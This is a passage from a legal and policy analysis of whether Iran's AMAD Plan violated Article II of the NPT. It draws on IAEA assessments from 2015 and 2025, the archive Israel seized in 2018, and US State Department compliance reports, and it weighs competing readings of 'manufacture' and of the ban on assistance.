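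The IAEA had received no new information on procurement, testing or fuzing since 2011, so it neither confirmed nor withdrew those allegations. Chin and Lincy (2015) complain in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* that in most of the twelve areas the IAEA merely repeated its earlier evidence. Even when it reached a view about a piece of equipment, it usually said that the item had characteristics "relevant to a nuclear explosive device", which leaves open what Iran wanted the equipment for.

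### Detonators and multipoint initiation

An implosion bomb uses conventional explosives to squeeze a core of fissile material from all sides at once, so its makers need detonators that fire almost simultaneously. Exploding bridgewire detonators can do this, and Iran admits developing them. It told the IAEA that its Ministry of Defence had decided in December 2000 to make work with conventional explosives safer.

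To support this, Iran gave the IAEA a list of five accidents in May 2014. The IAEA found that they did not fit the dates and were unrelated to the detonator programme. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which had happened in the right period, although at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also said that around 2007 its oil and gas industry had found a need for such detonators in equipment for deep boreholes, and the IAEA accepted that this was compatible with industry practice. But a need that arose around 2007 cannot explain work done several years earlier, and the IAEA noted that Iran had still not explained its activities in 2000–2003.

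In 2011 the IAEA recognised that the detonators had non-nuclear uses, "albeit few". By 2015 it acknowledged that their use for civilian and conventional military purposes was growing. The detonators Iran had made a decade earlier had become weaker evidence of a weapons programme because more people were using the technology for other purposes. A fixed list of suspicious equipment would go out of date in the same way.

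Multipoint initiation is harder for Iran to explain. The technique sets off an explosive charge over its whole surface, which helps compress a bomb's core evenly. Nuclear-weapon states told the IAEA that some known nuclear devices used the specific concept Iran had access to. The IAEA also had strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with this work. He had spent much of his career in his own country's weapons programme and was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. Chin and Lincy name him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet weapons scientist. Iran confirms that he was there but says he was helping it make nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds produced with explosives.

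Iran's account of multipoint initiation changed. In 2008 it told the IAEA that the subject was "not understandable" to it and that it had done no such work. In 2015 it said that it had needed the technology for conventional weapons since the mid-1990s, and it showed the IAEA examples of a device, some of which it had fired. The two answers are compatible only if the earlier denial was about hemispherical systems, the shape that matters most for a bomb. Iran still denies having built one. The IAEA had information from a member state about at least one large hemispherical experiment in 2003. In 2011 the IAEA placed the experiment in the region of Marivan, but in 2015 it corrected this to a location called "Marivan".

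The IAEA found only a "small number" of alternative applications for the technology, so it is better evidence than the detonators, and the two together are stronger evidence than either alone. A conventional explanation remained possible, however.

### The chamber at Parchin

To check whether a bomb design will work before building it, designers can run hydrodynamic experiments, in which they detonate conventional explosives around a mock core and measure how it compresses. The core can be made of a substitute material, so the experiment need not involve any safeguarded material. In 2011 the IAEA called such experiments "strong indicators of possible weapon development".

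Governments told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran had installed a large cylindrical chamber for these tests at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, and then put up a building around it. Inspectors visited Parchin twice in 2005 but did not go to this building because they didn't yet know about it. In February 2012 the IAEA asked for access to it. Over the next three years, satellite images appeared to show Iran covering the building, replacing or refurbishing its outer walls, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area.

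The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, finally entered the building on 20 September 2015. He saw signs of recent refurbishment but no chamber. Samples from the site contained none of the chemical traces the IAEA would have expected if Iran had stored chemicals for explosives there for years. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material. When Iran disputed the satellite evidence in October, the IAEA obtained more images, which supported the earlier signs that a large cylindrical object had been there in the summer of 2000.

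The IAEA therefore rejected Iran's explanation of the building, which was probably false. It had good evidence of a cylinder, but it never stated that Iran had carried out hydrodynamic tests there. Iran stripped the building after inspectors asked to see it, which is suspicious and may also have destroyed the proof.

### Computer modelling

The IAEA's firmest conclusion was about computer modelling, which left no equipment behind. It assessed that Iran had "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device" before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. For most of the hardware, it said only that the items were relevant to a bomb.

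The evidence came largely from other governments. Two of them had described studies from 2008 and 2009 of how a bomb's core would behave under compression and how large an explosion would follow. The IAEA had seen the results and could not identify any other use for them. By 2015 it had also noticed that this material resembled papers Iranian researchers had published openly, with matching text and some of the same parameters. Iran attributed the published work on neutrons to a named researcher, and in April 2015 it showed the IAEA that researcher's doctoral thesis on the subject. It said that nobody in Iran had ever modelled a nuclear device. It refused to discuss its modelling of high explosives on the grounds that the work was for conventional weapons.

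The IAEA added that the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented" and that some of the explosives modelling also applied to conventional arms. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association used this qualification to correct a *New York Times* report that Iran had been "actively designing a nuclear weapon until 2009". Davenport writes in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4* that such modelling would be necessary for a weapon but not sufficient for a design.

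It is hard to draw a legal line here because the detonators were physical objects with a plausible innocent use, while at least some of the modelling had no such use but produced only calculations.

### "Feasibility and scientific studies"

The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive "as a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and some activities afterwards. These activities "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies" and the acquisition of certain skills and capabilities. The IAEA found no credible sign that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the work.

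Amano (2015), in *IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, acknowledged that the IAEA could not reconstruct every detail but had clarified enough to assess the whole picture. Its assessment was close to that of US intelligence agencies, which judged with high confidence in 2007 that Iran had halted an organised weapons programme in the autumn of 2003.

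Iranian officials treated the result as a partial vindication. The Iran Primer's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program* quotes Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, calling the affair a "fabricated case". Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of Iran's national security council, considered parts of the report false. David Albright, a former weapons inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, and two colleagues responded that the true extent of the work was probably far greater.

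The IAEA was under political pressure to finish its investigation. Iran had said it would not carry out the nuclear deal until the investigation was over, and the six powers wanted the deal to go ahead. This pressure helps explain why the IAEA published a "final" assessment while it still lacked answers from Iran on several subjects, and why the Board of Governors closed the matter on 15 December 2015. It doesn't show that the IAEA softened its findings.

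### The archive Israel seized in 2018

In early 2018 Israeli agents took part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse outside Tehran. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) puts the material at about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on discs, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the whole archive. A team from Harvard's Belfer Center wrote the paper after travelling to Tel Aviv in January 2019 to examine samples and hear briefings. Kindler, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says the Israeli government invited them. They therefore saw a selection made by a government that strongly opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, although the Belfer Center says that the IAEA and the United States received all the material taken.

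The most important documents concern Iran's goal. Arnold and colleagues report an approved and budgeted plan to manufacture five nuclear weapons and conduct an underground test. They also report that at least one document names a committee that approved the decision, whose members included then-president Mohammad Khatami and Hassan Rouhani, who later became president. If the documents are genuine, they show that Iran's purpose was to build a bomb, whereas the IAEA had assessed in 2015 only that Iran's activities were relevant to one.

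Other documents concern particular sites and projects. FDD (2019), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes a contract to build a secret underground complex at Parchin as part of Project 110, AMAD's project to develop and build warheads. The IAEA had not known that the site belonged to AMAD. The contract is evidence that Iran commissioned the tunnels, but their purpose has to be inferred. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues (2019) think that the "most likely purpose" was making uranium metal components, and they consider satellite images consistent with this.

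The Institute for Science and International Security's reading of the archive challenges the IAEA's conclusion about feasibility studies. Its *Shock Wave Generator for Iran's Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that the documents indicate Iran had finished almost two thirds of the tasks in its project on initiating explosives by around 2002, and that it carried out a full-scale hemispherical test at Marivan. The institute infers from the planned completion date of July 2003 that Iran may have finished the remaining third before the halt. The claim about the test is more important, because it contradicts Iran's statement that it did no hemispherical work and because a full-scale test is hard to describe as merely a feasibility study.

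The archive also gives some reason to doubt that the programme halted abruptly. Albright, Heinonen and Stricker (2018), in *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, cite documents from mid-2003 in which Iranian officials were deciding how to disperse the programme's parts. They interpret these as a plan to divide it into covert and overt halves. Arnold and colleagues are more cautious and say that the archive does not establish what plan, if any, Iran had for nuclear weapons after the halt. Iran may have scattered the staff and preserved their knowledge to start a smaller secret programme, or to keep the option of a bomb without working towards one.

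In a later journal version, Arnold and colleagues conclude that Iran made more technical progress than outsiders had understood, and had help from foreign scientists and access to several foreign weapon designs. This goes further than the IAEA's 2015 finding but doesn't quite contradict it, because the IAEA said only that it could not trace any of Iran's activities directly to a design from the smuggling network. Iran could still have obtained designs. Even on the least favourable account, Iran never had the weapons-grade uranium or plutonium that the five bombs would have needed. Iran Watch identifies this material as the main thing the programme lacked.

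### Undeclared sites and missing uranium

The archive helped revive an investigation into nuclear material, on which the 2015 assessment had been most favourable to Iran. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors visited three undeclared locations, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found particles of man-made uranium at each (IAEA, 2025). They also asked about Lavisan-Shian, a site Iran had cleared long before. The Board then requested a full account of undeclared nuclear material in Iran, which the IAEA provided on 31 May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025).

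The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, point out that the IAEA did not name the programme, but they identify it as the AMAD Plan. They summarise its findings site by site:

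- At Lavisan-Shian, Iran processed natural uranium metal in 2003 to make small neutron sources, put them into scaled-down implosion systems and tested these with explosives. The Jerusalem Post quotes the IAEA's dates for two tests, 15 February and 3 July 2003.
- At Marivan, Iran carried out four explosive tests in 2003 with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems. It was also planning a "cold test", a rehearsal of a complete device without weapons-grade uranium in its core. The IAEA does not know whether this took place.
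- At Varamin, Iran ran a small plant for converting uranium, and cleared it out in late 2003 and 2004.
- At Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran, Iran stored equipment and nuclear material from the earlier work until 2018. The IAEA does not know where they are now.

In 2015 the IAEA had reached no firm conclusion about neutron sources, but it now assessed that Iran had made and tested them. It had also found no sign in 2015 of a secret fuel cycle beyond what Iran had admitted, but a hidden conversion plant at Varamin would be part of one. The tests at Marivan suggest that the 2015 description of the work as "feasibility and scientific studies" understated how far it had gone.

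In 2011 inspectors measured 19.8 kilograms less uranium at a laboratory in Tehran than Iran had declared. By 2015 the IAEA had decided that the discrepancy was within the normal uncertainty of such measurements. In 2025 it assessed that experiments at the laboratory had produced about 10 kilograms of undeclared uranium metal, and that some of this had gone into the neutron sources. It could not determine whether the rest was still missing, had been consumed in other work, or had been mixed with declared material. The amount is small, and natural uranium cannot fuel a bomb, but its use means that some of the warhead work involved material that Iran was legally obliged to declare. The IAEA had already found in March 2022 that Iran breached its safeguards obligations by failing to declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2023).

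Iran rejected the findings within days. *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) attributes the allegations about the sites to forged documents from Israel and the uranium particles to probable sabotage. It says that Varamin extracted sodium sulphate, Turquzabad held industrial scrap, and the explosions at Marivan were carried out to dispose of old munitions. It also objects that the IAEA published its claims about neutron sources and uranium metal without first discussing them with Iran, and that the Board had closed these matters in 2015. It says that the material at the laboratory had been under IAEA seal since 2003.

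Some of these replies are stronger than others. A seal applied in 2003 cannot show what happened to uranium before then, and sabotage would have to explain particles at three separate sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* also rejects the argument about closure, because the IAEA must still account for nuclear material used long ago. Iran's objection to the source of the evidence for the explosive tests is stronger. The IAEA collected the uranium particles itself, but its account of the tests appears to depend heavily on documents and photographs from another state. Those documents may well be genuine, since they fit information the IAEA had received years before Israel seized the archive. But uranium particles alone cannot show that Iran tested an implosion system on a particular day in 2003.

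## Did the AMAD Plan break Article II?

The answer depends on what "manufacture" means and, under two of the three readings, on facts that Iran disputes. If only a finished bomb counts, Iran did not break Article II, because it never had the fissile material to finish one. If parts usable only in a bomb also count, it probably did, though that conclusion depends on a few explosive tests in 2003. If a weapons purpose is enough, it almost certainly did, as long as the archive Israel seized in 2018 is genuine. The United States accused Iran of violating Article II in 2005, before most of the evidence about AMAD was public, and has not repeated the accusation in its later reports.

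### Five activities under three readings

| Activity | Finished-device reading | Component reading | Purpose reading | Main fact in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detonators | No breach | No breach, since they have other uses | Breach, if Iran wanted them for a warhead | Why Iran developed them in 2000–2003 |
| Multipoint initiation | No breach | Breach, if Iran built a system with no other use | Breach, if Iran wanted it for a warhead | Whether Iran built and tested a hemispherical system |
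| Computer modelling of a device | No breach | No breach, since nobody made a part | Probable breach | Whether it happened; Iran denies it |
| Missile payload studies | No breach | No breach | Evidence of purpose more than a breach | Whether the documents are authentic |
| Coordinating organisation | No breach | No breach | Evidence of purpose more than a breach | Whether AMAD was a weapons programme |

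Under the finished-device reading, Iran doesn't need to dispute the evidence, because even an approved plan for five warheads would be lawful until Iran completed the first one.

Under the component reading, none of the AMAD Plan's work breached Article II, except perhaps multipoint initiation. That includes the payload studies, because a missile's payload chamber is not part of the explosive. Multipoint initiation has a few uses outside nuclear weapons, so having the technology is not in itself a breach. But the IAEA now assesses that Iran tested full-scale hemispherical systems at Marivan in 2003, and Iran has offered no conventional use for such a system, because it denies having built one. The neutron sources that the IAEA describes at Lavisan-Shian are at least as damaging to Iran's case, because it is hard to see an industrial reason to build one into an implosion system.

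Iran could reply that these were test models that its engineers destroyed in the tests and never meant to put in a bomb. Foster's prototype example only partly rebuts this, because he meant a prototype *nuclear explosive device*, and an implosion system without a fissile core cannot cause a nuclear explosion. On the component reading, a breach is therefore probable if the IAEA's 2025 account is right, and much less probable if its 2015 account is right.

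Under the purpose reading, the modelling is the easiest case, because Iran was modelling a nuclear explosive device. The detonators are harder because they have an innocent use, so a lawyer would have to connect them to the weapons plan described in the archive. The payload studies fit Foster's test less well. He referred to activities whose purpose was to acquire an explosive device, and engineers who fit a warhead to a missile assume that someone else will supply the warhead. Their work, like the plan's central management, is better treated as evidence of what the explosives work was for.

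### The American finding of 2005

The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation and Disarmament Agreements* (2005) was the first edition of this report to Congress to specify which articles of the NPT a country had violated. The department thought the distinction mattered because a state could break Article III, on safeguards, by mistake, but could break Article II only deliberately.

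It offered no "bright-line" rule for Article II. Officials instead had to consider "the totality of the facts", including their judgement of a state's purpose. The department listed five warning signs that a supposedly peaceful programme might have a weapons purpose:

- undeclared nuclear facilities;
- purchases that do not suit a civil programme, perhaps through front companies or with false statements about who will use the goods;
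- tighter security than a civil installation needs;
- safeguards violations that suggest deliberate concealment and not mere mistakes;
- a programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes but a great deal for weapons, such as making heavy water when the country's civil reactors use only light water.

The department added that "the acquisition or testing of the non-nuclear components" of a bomb would be "a more direct indicator". It attributed this point to Foster but broadened it to include buying components as well as making them, and dropped his restriction to parts with no other use. Under the department's wording, a detonator test could therefore count as such an indicator.

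Foster's criteria deserve more weight than a statement made only to senators, because some other governments probably heard them before the treaty opened for signature. According to the full text of his statement, which the Congressional Research Service reprints, American representatives gave these criteria when others asked "in the course of the negotiation" what "manufacture" would cover. Foster didn't identify who had asked.

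The case against Iran in 2005 was almost entirely about nuclear material. The U.S. State Department described a centrifuge programme that Iran first said began in 1997 and later said began in 1985, and a workshop that Iran called a watch factory before admitting that it had tested centrifuges there. The department also argued that Iran had too little uranium to fuel even one power reactor for its lifetime, and that Iran wasted more energy by burning off natural gas at its refineries than its planned reactors would produce. The published section on Iran contains nothing about detonators, warhead modelling or missile payloads. The closest it comes to those subjects is the production of polonium-210, a material used in many nuclear triggers, and the demolition of a building at Lavisan.

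The department said that its findings also drew on classified information, which may have covered warhead work. SpaceWar's *Global ArmsControl System Has Mixed Success US* quotes a State Department official who defended the conclusion as "the best analysis that you can" make from all the available evidence. But readers can check only the published case, which concerns enrichment, plutonium and concealment. The finding is therefore weak support for the claim that warhead research breaks Article II. It does show that the United States was willing to infer a breach from fuel-cycle work, which is further from a bomb than warhead research is.

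The five signs are also less useful for AMAD than for an enrichment plant, because most of them compare a programme with a civil nuclear one. Iran usually said the explosives work was for conventional weapons. A conventional weapons laboratory would also be secret and well guarded, and in a country under sanctions it might well buy equipment through front companies. To assess AMAD, one needs to ask whether the work makes sense for conventional arms.

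In wording its finding, the department also treated attempts as though Article II named them. It concluded that Iran "is pursuing an effort to manufacture nuclear weapons", and had sought and received assistance "in violation of Article II". Article II bans manufacture but does not mention an effort to manufacture. But earlier in the report, the department had defined a violation as "an effort to manufacture or otherwise acquire" a weapon. Treating attempts as violations may be good policy, but it needs an argument. Quoting Foster does not supply one, because he said only that a weapons purpose would "tend to show" a breach.

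### How later reports worded the finding

The table summarises the conclusions about Iran in successive editions of the State Department's report. Where an edition is not available in full, the wording comes from the 2005 edition or the Congressional Research Service.

| Edition | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1993 | Iran's nuclear intentions were "suspect despite its NPT adherence" |
| 2003 | Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons, and aspects of this violated its "NPT commitments" |
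| 2005 | Iran was pursuing an effort to manufacture weapons and had received assistance, in violation of Article II |
| 2010 | The issues underlying the 2005 conclusion "remain unresolved" |
| 2016 | The issues that had led to earlier findings "had been resolved" |
| 2025 | Iran did not manufacture a nuclear weapon in 2024; it was violating Article III |

Christopher Ford, who had served in the State Department under George W. Bush, attacked the 2010 change in the Hudson Institute's *Dumbing Down Iranian Compliance Analysis*. He counted 162 words on the meaning of Article II in 2010, compared with 639 in 2005. The Obama administration had kept the idea that purpose matters but deleted the five warning signs. Ford thought it deleted them because they pointed too clearly to a violation it no longer wanted to allege.

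Ford also accused the administration of misreporting the earlier finding. According to him, the 2005 edition found Iran in breach of the bans on both manufacture and assistance, but the 2010 edition mentioned only the breach of the ban on assistance. The sentence in the 2005 edition is ambiguous, because the words "in violation of Article II" come right after the mention of assistance and might not apply to the effort to manufacture. Ford's reading is probably right, though, because elsewhere the 2005 edition lists Iran among four countries that did not comply with Article II, and quotes both bans.

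He is less convincing when he says that the administration had decided Iran was not in violation, because calling the issue "unresolved" leaves it undecided. The 2016 edition went further, but its word, "resolved", is also vague. That edition appeared months after the IAEA's Board closed its investigation, so "resolved" might mean that Iran had answered the questions, that the 2015 nuclear deal had dealt with them, or only that the Board had stopped asking. The wording that the Congressional Research Service quotes does not withdraw the 2005 finding.

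By 2025 the department was using a much stricter test for a violation, at least in practice. The U.S. State Department (2025) found that Iran had "no credible peaceful purpose" for its stockpile of highly enriched uranium, and criticised Iran for failing to explain uranium particles at two undeclared sites. In 2005 these findings would have counted as three of the department's five warning signs: secret sites, suspicious safeguards violations and a programme that made no civil sense. Yet the department concluded that Iran was not manufacturing a weapon, and said that Iran *would* violate Article II if it manufactured one or sought help to do so.

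American officials may have quietly moved towards a narrower reading of "manufacture", or they may still have used the purpose test but believed Iran hadn't decided to build a bomb. The second explanation is more likely, because American intelligence assessments had been reporting for years that Iran hadn't made that decision. If so, even the United States, the main supporter of the purpose reading, did not think that deliberately moving closer to a bomb was enough to break Article II. It also wanted evidence of a decision to build one, which the archive appears to contain for AMAD. The 2025 edition appeared in April, before the IAEA published its account of the implosion tests.

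### Proving purpose, and whether purpose is enough

Some critics of the purpose test, including Spies and Acton, object that a state's intent is hard to prove. Ford accepted that assessing intent is a judgement call, but thought this unavoidable because inspectors were unlikely to find a document stating a plan to build a bomb. He argued that without the test, a state could claim that any dual-use work was lawful as long as it was under safeguards.

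Eight years after he wrote this, Israel seized something close to his imaginary memo, a plan for five weapons. The plan would remove most of the difficulty of inferring purpose from equipment, leaving a dispute over whether it is authentic and which activities it covered. Investigators can examine both questions with ordinary methods, such as comparing the documents with procurement records and uranium samples. Unless the archive is a forgery, the evidential objection is weak in the case of AMAD, though it remains strong for a country like Iran in 2024, whose leaders had apparently kept their options open.

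The other objection is about law, and better evidence does not answer it. Daniel Joyner, an American scholar of international law, defines manufacturing a weapon more narrowly, as physically building it or its component parts. On this view, a signed order to build five bombs proves what a government wanted, but the government has not manufactured anything until its engineers start making parts. The wording of Article II supports him. If he is right, the computer modelling did not break Article II, but the hardware work at Marivan and Lavisan-Shian might have.

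In 2021 the Congressional Research Service wrote that whether Iran had violated the NPT "is unclear". It said that Iran's safeguards breaches appeared to violate Article III, and that Iran "may also have violated" Article II's bans on manufacture and on assistance. It noted that the 2007 American intelligence estimate described a military programme to develop nuclear weapons, which "could be a violation", but gave no details of the work. Its only source for saying that some experts reject the intent-based approach is a personal communication with Andreas Persbo of a London verification institute. That is thin evidence of a division among experts, although Joyner's work shows that the disagreement is real. Governments have also been cautious. In 2012 the British foreign secretary, William Hague, would not say whether Iran had violated Article II when a member of Parliament asked him.

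This judgement was reasonable in 2021, when the IAEA had not yet published its conclusions about the implosion tests. The meaning of "manufacture" is still no clearer, but there is now much more evidence that Iran made hardware.

Iran maintains that it never worked on nuclear weapons and that AMAD was not part of a weapons programme. If that is true, Iran did not breach Article II under any reading, because studies for conventional arms or the oil industry have no forbidden purpose. The legal fallback for Iran and its defenders, as Ford describes their position, is that the treaty bars only work on actual weapons. The IAEA's 2015 conclusion that AMAD never went beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" fits this argument, although the IAEA was describing how far the work had gone, not interpreting Article II.

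The legal argument is hard to combine with Iran's denials, because it is most useful to a state that admits studying a warhead and says it stopped before making one. Iran has never admitted this, so it has to defend improbable explanations for particular sites when it might have had a respectable legal argument about all of them.

### Help from abroad

A state can also breach Article II by seeking or receiving "any assistance in the manufacture" of a nuclear explosive. The ban covers mere requests and assistance of any kind. The article does not say that the assistance must come from a government, so help from a private scientist or a smuggling network could count.

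Article II's ban on seeking or receiving assistance in manufacture may also cover designs, which the component reading otherwise permits. A foreigner who hands over a bomb design might be assisting in manufacture even if drawing the design is not manufacture, just as an architect assists in building a house without building it herself. The U.S. State Department used this reasoning in 2005 when it found that Libya had violated Article II, although Libya was far from completing a bomb. The department cited Libya's interest in nuclear weapons, its purchases from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, and the weapon design documents it had received.

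The best candidate for prohibited assistance is the help Iran may have received from a foreign expert who worked there from about 1996 to 2002. If he helped Iran develop a hemispherical initiation system for a warhead, he was assisting with a part of the bomb, and Iran received that assistance whether or not it finished the system. But Iran still disputes what he was there to do.

The Khan network is a harder case because the centrifuge designs and parts it gave Iran can also serve a civil enrichment plant. According to Ford's Hudson Institute essay, the State Department in 2010 described the help Iran had received as assistance that "could be used" in making weapons, but that phrase would also describe much ordinary nuclear trade. The centrifuges would count as assistance in *manufacture* only if they were meant for a bomb, so this case also depends on the argument about purpose. The purpose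 of weapon designs is not in doubt. Arnold and colleagues conclude from the archive that Iran had access to several, which would put Iran close to Libya's position.

The case against Iran is therefore simpler under the ban on assistance than under the ban on manufacture, at least for the expert and the designs. But the ban covers only assistance "in the manufacture" of a weapon, so a lawyer who thinks that manufacture had not begun could say that Iran only received help preparing for it. The negotiators had considered a ban on help with preparation and left it out. Under this argument, however, a state could also collect complete bomb designs from abroad, and the ban on *seeking* help would be nearly pointless, since a state normally seeks help before it starts to build.

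### Did stopping in 2003 cure the breach?

In international law, a state that stops breaking a rule generally remains responsible for having broken it. The United States has treated Article II this way. In 2005 the U.S. State Department found that Libya had violated the article before it gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, and that Iraq had done so before 1991. It also said that a state should not escape responsibility for its violations by withdrawing from the treaty, and that later cooperation does not rule out a finding of noncompliance with safeguards. If AMAD broke Article II, Iran remained responsible for that breach even after the halt order ended it.

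Besides stopping its programme, Libya revealed it, handed over sensitive equipment and let inspectors check its new declarations. Iran halted AMAD in secret, kept some of the equipment until 2018 and still denies that the programme existed. Keeping the equipment was probably not a new breach of Article II, which bans making or acquiring nuclear explosives and does not mention storing parts of them. But it explains why other governments could not treat the matter as finished when Iran did.

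The work after 2003 has to be judged separately. Under the component reading, any modelling between 2005 and 2009 was lawful, like the earlier modelling. Under the purpose reading, we cannot assume that Iran still had its 2003 goal, because it had cancelled the organised programme and may have wanted only to preserve its knowledge. Ford objected that Iran had halted only the warhead work, perhaps the least significant part of the effort, and had continued enrichment. That is a good reason to doubt that Iran had given up its ambitions, but wanting the option to build a bomb is weaker evidence of manufacture than planning to build five.

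American reports have not treated old violations consistently. In its 2025 report, the U.S. State Department still recorded that North Korea had been violating Article II when it announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but the report's finding on Iran does not mention any past violation of Article II.

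## Who decides whether ambiguous work is a violation?

No court or committee has the job of deciding whether a state has broken Article II. The Congressional Research Service found no mechanism in the NPT for determining that a party has violated it, and no formal procedure elsewhere. The parties could make such a finding at their review conferences, held every five years, but those conferences normally work by consensus, so the accused state could block it.

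Other bodies decide related questions. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors decides whether a country has complied with its safeguards agreement. The UN Security Council decides whether a situation threatens international peace. Each government also judges for itself what its rivals are doing, and in 2025 and 2026 two governments went to war after doing so.

### What the IAEA may investigate

Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general when it began investigating Iran, said in a 2005 interview quoted by the Congressional Research Service that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". He said its mandate was to make sure that a country declared all its nuclear material. In February 2006 he told the Board that "absent some nexus to nuclear material", the IAEA had only limited legal authority to check for possible weapons work.

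This is why the American diplomat's 2005 warning about a state that builds the whole non-nuclear shell of a bomb was realistic. Such a state wouldn't have to falsify its accounts as long as it kept nuclear material out of the workshop.

The IAEA can still ask to see such a workshop. It doesn't have to suspect that nuclear material is there before it asks, although its member states disagree about when a country must grant access. If a country refuses, the director general can call for a special inspection. The Board can then demand access as "essential and urgent" and report a refusal to the Security Council. The Congressional Research Service thinks the Board is more likely to approve an inspection if the site is closely connected with nuclear material, so the limit ElBaradei described affects this procedure too.

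The Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to safeguards, lets the IAEA demand more information and visit more places. Iran signed one in December 2003 but never ratified it. Iran applied it until 2006, and again under the 2015 nuclear deal until February 2021.

The IAEA's investigation of AMAD depended heavily on small amounts of uranium. The agency published its account of Iran's implosion tests in 2025, at the end of an inquiry into undeclared nuclear material. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, said in March 2020 that the uranium particles mattered because they suggested activities and material outside international supervision, "about which we know not the origin or the intent". If Iran's engineers had used no uranium, the IAEA would still have had documents about the tests, but a much weaker legal basis for demanding that Iran explain them.

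### From safeguards breaches to sanctions

Governments that suspected Iran of wanting a bomb therefore pursued it over safeguards. Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who reports it to the Board. The Board must then call on the state to remedy it, and must report the case to the Security Council. The Board treated this process as a matter of judgement, although the Statute makes it sound almost automatic.

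In November 2003 ElBaradei reported that Iran had failed many times to declare nuclear material, facilities and experiments, including centrifuge tests and the separation of plutonium. But Iran had agreed with France, Germany and the United Kingdom the previous month to suspend enrichment, so the Board did not send the case to the Security Council. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005. On 24 September the Board found that Iran's failures "constitute non compliance", citing ElBaradei's 2003 report for details. The Board had known about the failures for nearly two years, but the diplomacy had changed. It still did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, after Iran had announced that it would restart its centrifuge research.

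Another part of the 2005 resolution came closer to the subject of Article II. The Board said that Iran's history of concealment, the nature of its activities and the "resulting absence of confidence" that its programme was exclusively peaceful had raised questions for the Security Council. The Board therefore did not have to find that Iran was making a weapon, which would have been much harder to establish than a lack of confidence.

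The Security Council did not have to find a violation either, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it respond to any "threat to the peace". Its decisions bind UN members even where they conflict with other agreements. In July 2006 the Council used this power to require Iran to suspend enrichment. The IAEA Board had already asked for the suspension, but Iran had no legal obligation to agree. Between December 2006 and June 2010 the Council adopted four further resolutions, which imposed restrictions and sanctions. The last one also prohibited work on ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, although Article II does not mention missiles.

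In effect, the Council wrote new rules for one country that were more specific than the treaty's. Iran had to stop enriching uranium because the Council ordered it to, and no one had to show that enrichment was a form of manufacture. In one of its resolutions, the Council even acknowledged Iran's right to civil nuclear energy under Article IV.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that the lack of a ruling on Iran's compliance with the NPT "apparently had little practical effect", since the Council acted anyway. That is fair as far as sanctions are concerned, but nobody ever ruled on the warhead work. When Amano presented his final assessment in December 2015, he said it answered whether Iran had carried out activities relevant to a nuclear explosive and whether it was still doing so. He did not address whether those activities were lawful, and he left the next step to the Board.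 The Board adopted a resolution that "closes the Board's consideration" of the matter, also without addressing lawfulness. The resolution did not clear Iran, and American officials later maintained that the IAEA remained free to investigate new information.

### June 2025

The Board found Iran non-compliant for a second time on 12 June 2025. According to *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text that the Iranian news site Tabnak presents as a later IAEA report, the grounds were that Iran had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. Two weeks before the finding, the IAEA had described implosion tests at some of these locations, but the finding concerned Iran's duties under its safeguards agreement, and the Board again did not rule on the tests themselves.

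Israel attacked Iran the next day and continued its attacks until 24 June. The United States bombed three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Under the IAEA's Statute, the agency's Board reports a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council. The finding does not permit a member state to use force.

Israel's stated reason also differed from the Board's. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons. His claim rested on Israeli intelligence about current work, whereas the IAEA's account of the AMAD sites concerned a programme that had ended in the early 2000s. His claim also seemed to contradict Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, who had told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

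Both claims could have been true. A few scientists might have been doing calculations or experiments useful for a warhead while Iran's leaders had not decided to build one. An Israeli official could call that weaponization, and an American analyst could say that Iran was not building a bomb. Such work might be a breach under the purpose reading of Article II, but under the component reading it would probably be lawful until somebody made a component. Nobody had the authority to choose between these readings, so Israel acted on its own view of how much work was too much.

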